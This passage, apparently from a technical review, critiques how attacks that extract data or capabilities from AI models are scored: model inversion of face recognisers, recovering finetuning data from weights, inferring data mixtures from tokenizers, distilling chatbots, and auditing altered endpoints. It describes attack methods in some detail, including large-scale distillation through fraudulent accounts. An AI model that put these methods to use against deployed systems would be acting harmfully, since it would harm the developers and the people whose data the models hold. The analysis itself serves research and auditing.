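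$$\text{DDCS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i,\qquad s_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{d_i+c}&\text{if image } i \text{ has a match}\\[4pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here dᵢ is the average distance between image i and the reconstructions matched to it, or the smallest such distance in a "best case" version, and c is a constant that keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the distance is near zero.

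With five private photographs and c set to 1, an attack that reproduces all five exactly scores 1, while one that reproduces the same photograph five times scores 0.2. Both attacks have a feature distance of zero, and both would have 100% attack accuracy if the second classifier recognised the photographs.

Li and colleagues ran larger versions of this test with nearly 51,000 photographs of 1,000 people. In one, the "reconstructions" were a few real photographs of each person. Attack accuracy was close to 100% however few photographs they used, and DDCS rose as they added more. Feature distance would be zero throughout, because every reconstruction was a real photograph. In the other, they used all the private photographs plus extra copies of some. FID got worse with every batch of copies, although no private photograph was missing, while DDCS stayed high and stable.

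In that second test, FID correctly reflected a real change in the distribution caused by the copies, which would matter to an attacker who wanted to know how common each kind of photograph was. It was misleading only as a measure of how many photographs had leaked.

A real attack can have high accuracy but low *coverage*, which is the share of private images with at least one reconstruction nearby. What counts as "nearby" depends on how close together the private images are. PPA reached 97.7% attack accuracy against one of the face recognisers, but its coverage was only 0.32. Li and colleagues' own attack had the same accuracy and a coverage of 0.39, and it raised DDCS from 0.50 to 0.68.

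DDCS can also be misleading. It has no threshold for a successful match, so every reconstruction gets credit for matching some private image, however poor the likeness. Against the weakest recogniser, an attack with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.39, not far below the 0.50 that PPA scored with 97.7% accuracy. The matching also ignores identity, so a reconstruction meant to show one person can get credit for resembling someone else.

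The score also rises as the attacker submits more images, and Li and colleagues' attack pools the output of two generators, so comparisons should use equal numbers of reconstructions. The score also depends on the constant c. Most private photographs had no match, which would keep DDCS below 0.5 if c were 1. The scores for real attacks must therefore use a smaller value. With a very small c, a few near-perfect matches could dominate the average.

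A useful baseline would be the DDCS of faces drawn from the public generator before the attacker has used the victim model. Varied faces of strangers will be the nearest match to many private photographs, so only an improvement over that baseline is evidence that the victim model leaked anything.

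## Language models: recovering training documents and data mixtures

Some researchers judge text recovered from a language model by training a new model on it. The original model may have learned from millions of documents, and an attacker may be satisfied with different documents from which a model would learn the same things. Comparing the recovered text with the original documents, as an evaluator might compare a reconstructed face with photographs of the person, could miss this kind of success. Other researchers estimate only the proportions of the training mixture, such as how much of it was French or computer code.

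### Finding substitute documents

Developers often publish a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not its training data. Many release both a general *base* model and a *finetuned* version trained further on a smaller set of documents. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker with both versions can search for documents that could substitute for the finetuning data. The attacker already has the victim model, so a copy of it is useful only for testing the documents.

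Their method, SELECT, searches a public collection of text in three steps:

1. If the task is classification, the finetuned model labels every candidate document.
2. The attacker calculates how a training step on each document would change the weights in the base model's last layer.
3. The attacker builds up a set one document at a time, so that the combined change points from the base weights towards the finetuned weights.

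Write θ₀ for the base weights, θ_f for the finetuned weights and u(x) for the change that document x would cause. The paper's objective for a set of documents B then amounts to

$$\max_B\ \sum_{x\in B} u(x)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

As written, this formula adds up a separate score for each document, so the best set would be the highest-scoring documents. Morris and colleagues also test this simpler method, called *top-k*, and it does badly, probably because the top documents resemble one another. SELECT does much better, so in practice it must also account for how the documents' changes to the weights combine. For example, two documents that push the weights 45 degrees to either side of the target direction together push straight towards it.

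### Three scores for the same documents

The researchers score the selected documents against the real finetuning data in three ways. *Vocabulary overlap* compares the sets of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) in the two datasets. If A and B are those sets,

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

The overlap does not depend on how often each token appears, so a dataset containing only the word "the" would score 100% against almost any English text.

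For the second score, a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, meant to reflect the text's meaning. The score is the optimal transport distance between the two sets of embeddings, which measures how far one set would have to move to match the other.

The third score comes from retraining the base model on the selected documents and testing it on the victim's task. The researchers report accuracy for classifiers and *perplexity* for models that continue a text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

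Some victims were GPT-2 models finetuned on 10,000 examples of a classification task, such as sorting AG News articles into four topics. SELECT chose 1,000 documents from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which were in the real training data. In another experiment, the victims were Llama-3.2 models finetuned to continue ordinary documents. The table gives results for AG News and for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

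| Documents selected | AG News: overlap | AG News: distance | AG News: accuracy | Llama: overlap | Llama: distance | Llama: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.3% | 1.11 | 65.6% | 85.1% | 1.331 | 3.31 |
| Top-k | 82.6% | 1.11 | 48.0% | 85.1% | 1.329 | 9.93 |
| Lowest perplexity | 83.7% | 1.06 | 63.0% | 85.0% | 1.331 | 2.76 |
| Highest perplexity | – | 1.12 | 35.5% | 85.1% | 1.330 | 36.01 |
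| SELECT | 85.0% | 1.07 | 80.1% | 85.0% | 1.329 | 2.30 |
| Real finetuning data | – | – | 88.3% | – | – | 2.01 |

The table omits one vocabulary overlap figure because it is almost certainly a copying error. For the highest-perplexity documents, the paper gives 35.51 as both the overlap and the accuracy, and this method's two columns also match on the other two classification tasks. The results for the lowest-perplexity documents also contain suspicious repeats. Their overlap on DBpedia, which classifies encyclopedia entries into 14 kinds, is 63.04, the same as their accuracy on AG News.

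### Small differences in distance

On AG News, the lowest-perplexity documents were slightly closer to the real data than SELECT's were, but the model trained on them was 17 points less accurate. That accuracy, 63.04, is somewhat doubtful because the same figure appears more than once. Comparing random selection with top-k is safer. Their distances from the real data were the same to two decimal places, but their accuracies were 18 points apart.

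Smaller distances still tend to go with higher accuracy. Across the paper's seven selection methods, the rank correlation between smaller distance and higher accuracy is 0.67 for AG News, 0.94 for DBpedia and 0.49 for IMDB film reviews. SELECT had the highest accuracy on all three tasks, and the smallest distance on two of them.

The distance is much worse at showing how much better one selection is than another. Morris and colleagues checked its range by gradually replacing 1,000 selected texts with real training examples. The distance fell to 0.685 rather than zero because the full training set has 10,000 examples and most have no exact match among the 1,000. On AG News, SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gap between random selection and real data. It closed only about a tenth of the distance gap (1.11 to 1.07, where real data would give 0.685), if the range check also used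 AG News.

For Llama, the distance hardly distinguishes the methods. Every selection scored between 1.329 and 1.331, while perplexity ranged from 2.30 to 36.01. The figures are averages over three runs with no measure of spread, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 could easily be noise.

### Why the distance stayed flat

Morris and colleagues suggest that the distances are alike because the candidate documents were already very similar to the finetuning data. If so, the distances should also be small, but 1.33 is larger than any distance in the AG News experiment, where the attacker matched news with encyclopedia passages. If the embeddings have unit length, as they often do, two unrelated texts are typically about 1.41 apart. The paper also contradicts itself about the role of MS MARCO, a collection of web documents. In the description of the experiment, the victims learn from MS MARCO, but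 in the discussion of the results, it is the candidate pool.

Truncation may be a cause, since the researchers cut every text to 64 tokens, or fewer than 50 English words. A web page loses much more than a short news item does, so its embedding may reflect little of the page's content. But the models retrained on these same shortened texts had enormously different perplexities, so the 64 tokens must contain differences that the embeddings do not capture.

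Sample size explains why no method gets near zero, but not why the methods score alike, since the AG News experiment also compared 1,000 texts with 10,000 and its distances varied more. The way the researchers compute the distance might explain more of the similarity. When the exact calculation takes too much computation, they use the Sinkhorn algorithm, an approximation that spreads each text's mass over many destinations. With a lot of spreading, the result approaches the average distance between a random real text and a random selected one, which barely depends on the selection. The researchers don't say which of their results use this approximation.

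The embeddings are the most likely cause. They mostly capture what a text is about, whereas perplexity also depends on style, formatting and spelling. A model trained on the highest-perplexity documents had about eleven times the perplexity of one trained on randomly chosen documents, but the distance did not reflect what made those documents so unsuitable.

Two baselines would help settle the question. The evaluator could measure the distance between the real data and another 1,000 documents from the same source, which would show the distance to expect from a perfect recovery of the distribution. The evaluator could also find the nearest candidate to each real document and average those distances. No selection from the candidate pool can have a smaller transport distance than this average, so a high average would mean that the pool lacked documents close enough to the real ones.

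### What retraining can and can't test

Accuracy after retraining is the most useful score for an attacker who wants data that works, but it doesn't show that the data resemble the original. In the image experiments, random pixels were enough to train a fairly good copy of a house-number classifier. Here, randomly chosen Wikipedia passages gave 66% accuracy on news topics because the victim had labelled them. SELECT's choice of documents accounts for only the further 14 points it gained over random selection.

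A classifier retrained on recovered documents can score poorly even when the documents are of the right kind. When SELECT chose from DBpedia's own texts, the new classifier reached 60.3% accuracy on DBpedia, barely better than the 59.4% it reached with Wikipedia passages. A model trained on 10,000 real examples reached 88.0%. Most of the shortfall must come from how SELECT chose the documents or from how few it chose (1,000, or about 70 for each of the 14 classes).

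Simple baselines also matter because they can nearly match the method being tested. For the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, SELECT reached a perplexity of 2.61, and choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63.

The researchers trained each new model for up to 100 passes over the data and kept the version that did best on a validation set, although they assume the attacker has no validation data. Unless that set came from the selected documents, the reported accuracies are higher than a real attacker could rely on.

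In another test, Morris and colleagues mixed the real training data into the pool of candidates. Accuracy and distance both improved as the real data made up more of the pool. They take this as a sign that an attacker could locate leaked documents. Part of the improvement would occur even with random selection, which returns about 90% real documents from a pool that is 90% real. A more direct test would compare the share of real documents among those selected with their share of the pool.

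### Estimating proportions from the weights

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two sets of weights to estimate what share of the finetuning data came from each category. The method measures how strongly sample texts from each category would push the model's weights in the direction they moved during finetuning, then converts those measurements into shares. The researchers finetuned BERT and GPT-2, two small language models, on known mixtures so they could score each estimate by its mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true shares.

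The error averaged 0.046 (4.6 percentage points) for BERT and 0.104 (10.4 percentage points) for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares for all categories gave an error of 0.154, so the GPT-2 estimates reduced that error by only about a third.

Scores on this measure can't be compared between tasks with different numbers of categories. Guessing equal shares scored 0.069 on a task with ten categories. That looks better than the method's best BERT result on a task with three categories, 0.087, only because shares are smaller when there are more categories. The attacker in these tests could draw sample texts from the same source as the finetuning data.

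### What the order of merges reveals

In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) recover proportions from a language model's *tokenizer*, without using the model itself. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, which in English are single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. For example, "t" and "h" may become "th", which may later combine with "e" to form "the". The finished tokenizer contains the merges in the order the procedure made them.

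Each merge reveals that one pair was more common than every other pair at that point. Suppose the training text is a mixture of n categories with unknown shares αᵢ, and let cᵢ(p) be how often pair p occurs in category i after all the earlier merges. If the next merge was m, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,c_i(m)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,c_i(p)\qquad\text{for every other pair } p$$

The attacker can estimate the counts by applying the same merges to sample text from each category, so only the shares are unknown.

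An invented example with English and French shows how quickly these inequalities narrow the possibilities. The counts are per thousand characters.

| Merged pair (English, French) | Less common pair (English, French) | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "es" (10, 22) | "in" (20, 12) | At most 50% English |
| "th" (30, 3) | "qu" (2, 14) | At least 28% English |
| "an" (16, 9) | "en" (9, 14) | At least 42% English |

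In the first row, "es" is more common than "in" in French and less common in English. Since the tokenizer merged "es" first, English can't make up more than half of the text. Together, the three comparisons put the English share between 42% and 50%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, each chosen over a huge number of competing pairs, so the range of possible shares can become extremely narrow.

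The attacker's sample text never matches the training text exactly, so some of the inequalities will contradict one another. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and look for the shares that minimise the total violation. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

### Error against known mixtures

To test the method, the researchers trained 100 tokenizers for each type of mixture, choosing the categories and their shares at random. They score the estimates by mean squared error:

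$$\text{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat\alpha_i-\alpha_i)^2$$

Here α̂ᵢ is the estimated share of category i. They report the base-10 logarithm of the MSE, averaged over the 100 tokenizers, so a drop of 1 means the MSE is ten times smaller. The square root of the MSE is easier to interpret because it gives a typical error in percentage points.

| Mixture | Log error | Typical error | Best simple baseline | Random guess |
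|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | −7.30 | 0.02 points | 9 points | 20 points |
| 5 programming languages | −6.46 | 0.06 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| 5 kinds of English text | −3.74 | 1.3 points | 14 points | 20 points |
| 112 natural languages | −7.69 | 0.01 points | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

One baseline estimates a category's share from how compactly the tokenizer encodes its text. The other assigns each token to the category where it is most frequent and counts the tokens in each category. Random guessing is a weak comparison because guessing equal shares would roughly halve the squared error, although that lowers the logarithm of the error by only 0.3.

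The method is most accurate for natural languages because their common letter pairs differ so much. Books, web pages and academic papers in English share most of their vocabulary, so their proportions are harder to estimate.

These tests gave the attacker sample text from the same sources as the tokenizer's training data. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the log error rose from −7.66 to −3.53, which means the typical error grew from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. The larger error is still far below the roughly 12 points expected from random guessing, and it is a better guide to what an outsider can achieve with a commercial tokenizer. Counting pairs in more sample text stopped helping beyond a certain amount and then made the estimates worse, because it gave more precise counts for the wrong source.

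Some commercial tokenizers start from characters instead of bytes. For ten languages, this raised the typical error to about 0.9 points even with matching sample text. The attacker must also list every category in advance. The estimated shares must total 100%, so the method attributes text in a missing language to the languages on the list. When the researchers left out up to 50 of the 112 languages, the errors for the others grew but stayed well below random guessing.

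### Estimates without an answer key

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to published tokenizers. They estimate that the training text was 99% English for GPT-2's tokenizer, 63% code for GPT-3.5's, and 39% non-English for GPT-4o's. These figures fit what the models can do, but their developers haven't published the true shares, so nobody can calculate the error.

The estimates for different kinds of English text are more doubtful. For Meta's first LLaMA model, the method gives 23% books and 11% general web text, whereas Meta reported 4.5% and 82% for the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. This is plausible, so the estimate could be right for the tokenizer but not for the model. But the method may also be biased towards books. It found unexpectedly many behind GPT-2's tokenizer too, and it was least accurate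 on mixtures of different kinds of English text.

An attacker could check an estimate without reference data by training a new tokenizer on the estimated mixture and comparing its merges with the published list. Training a tokenizer on 10 gigabytes of text takes about ten minutes, so this version of the retraining test would take much less time than the one for SELECT. The test could reveal a poor estimate, but not a difference between the tokenizer's training data and the model's.

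Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, retested the method on new mixtures. Its average relative error was 9.1% for four languages and 15.1% for four kinds of text. Each category made up a quarter of the mixture, so these errors amount to a few percentage points. This is much closer to the result with mismatched sample text than to the best results.

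Their own method estimates how common each token was. They found that the relationship between a token's position in the merge order and its frequency is similar across very different collections, so they learn it from public text, apply it to the published tokenizer, and add up the estimated frequencies to get each category's share. This reduced the errors to about 3% for languages and 5% for kinds of text.

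The test favours their method, however. In a mixture of four equal parts, guessing equal shares gives an error of zero. When several categories use the same token, the method divides it among them according to its frequency in each category's public text, which pulls the estimate towards equal shares if the public collections are the same size. The tokenizer of SmolLM, a model with published training data, is a better test because one source supplied 87% of the text. On that tokenizer, their method had an error of about 6%, compared with 9.1% for Hayase's method.

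The errors for individual tokens may also be larger than they look. In one table, Zhang, Ren and colleagues describe their measure as a relative error in the logarithm of a token's share. If that description applies to all their results, an error of 3% for a token that makes up one in 100,000 tokens means the estimated share is off by a factor of about 1.4.

### Was one website in the data?

The order of a tokenizer's merges can reveal large proportions in the data mixture, but not whether a particular website was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers on half of 4,133 websites and tried to work out which half. They scored each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen website from the training data above one that was left out, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing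 merge orders gave an AUC of about 0.49. Looking for distinctive tokens gave 0.69 for a tokenizer with 80,000 tokens and 0.77 for one with 200,000.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains the difference by how tokens enter the vocabulary. A common string becomes a token whether or not one website is included, because a single website among some 2,000 hardly changes the order of common merges. But a rare string may become a token only because one website uses it constantly. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers contain a token for one Reddit user's name. Jain and colleagues raised the AUC to between 0.75 and 0.88 by measuring how much of a website's text consists of rare tokens.

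Despite that average, the attack misses most sites when false alarms must be rare, which matters if someone wants to accuse a company of using a particular site. When the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms, their attack detected 24% to 37% of the websites in the training data. With the three smaller vocabularies, it detected slightly fewer than Tong's attack did.

### Estimating the mixture from generated text

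An attacker without the weights or the tokenizer can still analyze a model's output. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to sort generated text into categories, then corrects the totals for the classifier's known misclassifications. For example, if the classifier labels 20% of legal text as news, the correction moves some of the text counted as news back to law.

The correction yields the mixture of the model's output, which matches the training mixture only if the model generates each kind of text in the same proportion as in its training data. A model later trained to answer questions politely probably doesn't. Data Proportion Detection, another approach in the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), estimates the training proportions from the generated ones without assuming they are equal. It does this with a formula that relates a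 model's training mixture to its performance, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the formula.

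## Chatbots: similar text and similar ability

The simplest way to judge a copy of a chatbot is to read its answers. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and, judging by this method, reported that their models almost matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built their own copies to test such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023).

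The researchers took most of their data from ChatGPT answers that users had already posted online, so they didn't need to query the model for it. They gathered about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. They then finetuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

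About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure is hard to interpret without the share of ties, because it counts ties in the copies' favour. Two identical chatbots would also score 70% if raters called 40% of pairs equal and split the rest evenly.

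### Better ratings, worse answers

The copies did much worse on tests with known answers. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None on ChatGPT's answers | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

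Broad imitation made both models worse at factual questions. It didn't improve their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, or on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Adding more conversations didn't help, and the crowd workers' ratings soon levelled off. Starting from a larger model improved both the ratings and the test scores, but the larger copy still answered fewer factual questions correctly than the smaller LLaMA had before imitation (15 against 17).

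Some of the drop on Natural Questions may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match. A copy trained on conversations may put the right name inside a long sentence and get no credit. The 6,000 targeted examples had answers of only a few words, so training on them taught the copy the expected format along with any facts. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training and the tests.

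They also measured how closely the copies' style matched ChatGPT's. The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, using a second answer to the same prompt.

| Measure of style | LLaMA | Copy, 20 million tokens | Copy, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
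| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column gives a baseline that most of the image studies lacked. ChatGPT's answers vary, so even a perfect copy would score only about 49 on word overlap. Relative to that score, the final copy closed 77% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. The list measure is less strict than it looks, because a model that answered everything with a list would score 100%.

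### Why style is easier to copy

Nearly every training example shows ChatGPT's tone and layout, while a particular fact may appear in one example or in none. A model can therefore learn the style from a small sample and apply it to any question, but knowing the style doesn't help it work out facts such as who sang a song. It has to have learned those during *pretraining*, the first stage of training on a huge body of text. Gudibande and colleagues estimate that the imitation data is roughly a thousandth the size of the pretraining data.

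On this view, finetuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. It may even do harm when the source model knows more than the copy, because it trains the copy to answer confidently when it can only guess. When the researchers asked about two machine learning algorithms, ChatGPT and the best copy both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong, which a crowd worker without training in the subject could easily miss.

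Imitating ChatGPT's manner did make the copies' text less toxic, partly because they had learned to decline the same sorts of request.

### Reasoning traces

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks would take an enormous imitation dataset or a better starting model, and that imitation was only a moderate concern for companies. The case for the first conclusion weakened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Before answering, R1 writes a long *reasoning trace* in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on problems with checkable answers.

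DeepSeek also used R1 for *distillation*, which means training one model (the *student*) on the outputs of another (the *teacher*). According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek finetuned its Qwen students on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and reported that the distilled models outperformed small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning. The 2023 finding that imitation does not improve problem solving no longer holds.

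In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues got a notable improvement in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples, so the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. It seems to matter more that a trace shows the student how to work on a problem, whereas a typical ChatGPT answer in 2023 mainly showed the result.

The student may not need correct traces. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that training on wrong solutions or removing words typical of reasoning had little effect on performance, but that the structure of the trace was critical. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, got comparable performance from copying the stylistic patterns of traces, even when some led to wrong answers.

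These results make style and ability harder to separate. A student model can learn by imitation both to use bullet points and to check its arithmetic, but only the checking makes its answers more accurate. The explanation from 2023 still fits, because the student may already be able to do the arithmetic and only need to learn to check it.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model trained to operate websites completed 41.5% of test tasks when it learned from the teacher's actions and full reasoning, and 33.6% when it learned without the reasoning. Cutting each block of reasoning to 500 or 250 characters lowered the success rate further, to 31.0% and 26.8% respectively, perhaps because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through.

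Companies now treat imitation as a serious concern. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### What the students gained

Distillation doesn't improve every ability equally. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested R1, six of its students and six comparison models from the same families. The table gives average accuracy on three of their tasks.

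| Task | Comparison models | R1's students | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 83.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Reasoning about relations | 78.7% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| Common-sense judgments about causes | 64.8% | 67.1% | 88.9% |

The students closed 78% of the gap to R1 on syllogisms but only about 10% on common sense. The common-sense gain comes entirely from the smallest student, and the other five did no better on average than their comparison models. A single overall accuracy would not show the difference between syllogisms and common sense.

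For the comparison, the researchers chose versions already finetuned to follow instructions, but DeepSeek started most of its students from raw pretrained models. Some of the differences may therefore come from the instruction training.

Distillation may also make a model more reliable without extending what it can do. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examines *on-policy distillation*, in which the student learns from the teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts. This raised every student's average accuracy on a single attempt, but that accuracy never reached the share of problems the student could solve in many attempts before distillation. The set of problems each student could solve at all barely changed. In one comparison, the student became able to solve only 3 new problems and could no longer solve 11 others.

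That is close to the 2023 view of finetuning as a way to bring out existing ability. The finding covers small students and one training method, so it doesn't rule out larger gains elsewhere. Yang, Huang and colleagues are more sceptical about the gains on mathematics. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, they argue that much of the improvement in finetuned small models comes from learning the expected format, and point out that changes to the questions easily disrupt their performance.

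The choice of teacher also affects the student's ability, though a stronger teacher isn't always better. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with under a billion parameters to summarise and label articles. On summaries, a teacher that reasoned before answering scored 88.6 and one that didn't scored 68.8. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9 respectively, while the same small model scored about 56 without distillation. On labelling, the two teachers tied and their students scored about the same.

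By contrast, *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that training a small student on a stronger model's polished solutions can leave it worse at mathematics than training it on its own solutions, even when the polished ones get higher quality ratings. In such cases, ratings of the text are a poor guide to its value as training data, as they were to the ability of the copies of ChatGPT. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that a stronger teacher's advantages can outweigh its mismatch with the student. It sensibly recommends checking first that distillation beats the student's starting performance.

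### The right amount of thinking on the wrong questions

Hu and Peng's team also tested whether the students learned when to reason at greater length. They measured effort by the length of the reasoning trace, divided each length by R1's average for that task, and computed the KL divergence between R1's distribution of effort and each student's. Distillation reduced this divergence, and the students' average effort ended up close to R1's.

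But the students' trace lengths didn't track those of their teacher, R1, any more closely than the comparison models' did. The researchers correlated trace lengths with R1's question by question, after adjusting for differences between tasks. The average correlation was 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for the comparison models, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The two scores can give opposite results. Suppose R1 writes 100 words on an easy question and 300 on a hard one, while a student does the reverse. Their length distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero, but the correlation is −1. FID can likewise be low when a copy produces the right images for the wrong prompts.

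There is stronger evidence that the students' effort became less like people's. Trace length correlated with human response times at 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the comparison models and 0.34 for the students. The researchers explain the drop in correlation by a "Linear Inflation Law", under which each student multiplies its original trace length by about 2.44 regardless of the question. This can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every length by the same number adds a constant to its logarithm, which leaves these correlations unchanged. The 2.44 comes from a regression on average length per unit of accuracy, so it describes the models' overall verbosity and is weak evidence about individual questions.

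### Scoring resemblance to the teacher

Other studies measure closeness in the text or inside the model:

- *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) counts human-sounding expressions, logical connectors and mathematical terms in the reasoning. A distilled model used them much as R1 did.
- *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) has a judge score agents that use software tools for similarity in wording, structure and behaviour.
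- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives teacher and student the same 128 traces and checks whether they direct their attention to the same sentences. Agreement rose after distillation.

The attention measure includes a control, the student's agreement with the teacher before distillation. Without this control, high similarity could just mean that two competent models handle the same text in similar ways.

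In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate other models' answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. They interpret a higher score as more distillation. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama-3.1-70B 3.63. An earlier version of GPT-4o itself scored 4.24, only slightly above Qwen-Max. Two models can write similar answers without distillation, because they learned from the same public text or because a question has one obvious answer.

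To validate the score, Lee and colleagues finetuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, presumably GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts. The model's similarity score rose with each pass over the data, so the score does respond to copying. But after the first pass, its average across the three sets of prompts was 4.12, lower than the score of Qwen-Max, whose training history is unknown. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging Qwen-Max would therefore also have missed this deliberate copy after one pass.

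A cleaner design varies only the teacher. *Imprinting* (2026) trains students on science and mathematics answers from three teachers, including one that tends to accept harmful requests and one that tends to avoid them. All three answer the same questions, every answer is correct, and none of the data involves harmful requests. If the students later respond differently to such requests, the difference must come from how the teachers wrote their answers.

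### Testing whether two models write the same text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of how customers can detect, from a model's text alone, that the company running it has changed it. Many companies run Meta's Llama models for customers, and a company can save money by storing the parameters less precisely (*quantization*) without telling anyone.

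The customer sends the same prompts to the company's service, or *endpoint*, and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several completions from each. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures whether completions resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source. The kernel, which defines resemblance, counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

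$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbb 1[y_i=y'_i]$$

Here L is the maximum length, and the test pads shorter completions. It compares only completions of the same prompt, so the overall score is an average over prompts. After scaling, a completion has a similarity of 1 with itself.

Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the endpoint answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.52, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.58. The squared MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. An evaluator who looked only at each model's most likely answer would see "yes" both times and miss the difference.

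Even two samples from the same model differ a little, so evaluators need to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance. They can pool the completions, shuffle them into two random groups many times and recompute the score each time. If the real score exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, they conclude that the models differ, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. The median power across several kinds of quantization and a watermark was 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 completions per prompt. A kernel that counts only identical completions did worse with small samples, because two 50-token passages are rarely identical.

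The position-by-position kernel can miss differences in how words combine. Suppose one model answers "red wine" or "white beer" equally often, and another answers "red beer" or "white wine" equally often. The two models never give the same answer, but each word is as common in each position for one model as for the other, so the MMD is exactly zero. The KL scores for robot controllers similarly ignored correlations between sensor readings. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that the changes companies make in practice usually show up.

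### Eleven endpoints out of 31

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, covering four Llama models. They allowed for two standard levels of precision, repeated each test on ten samples, and flagged an endpoint if at least half the tests rejected it. They flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B passed the test when asked to continue Wikipedia paragraphs but failed on programming problems and general instructions. A pass therefore applies only to the prompts tested, and even for those, a test with limited statistical power may have missed a difference.

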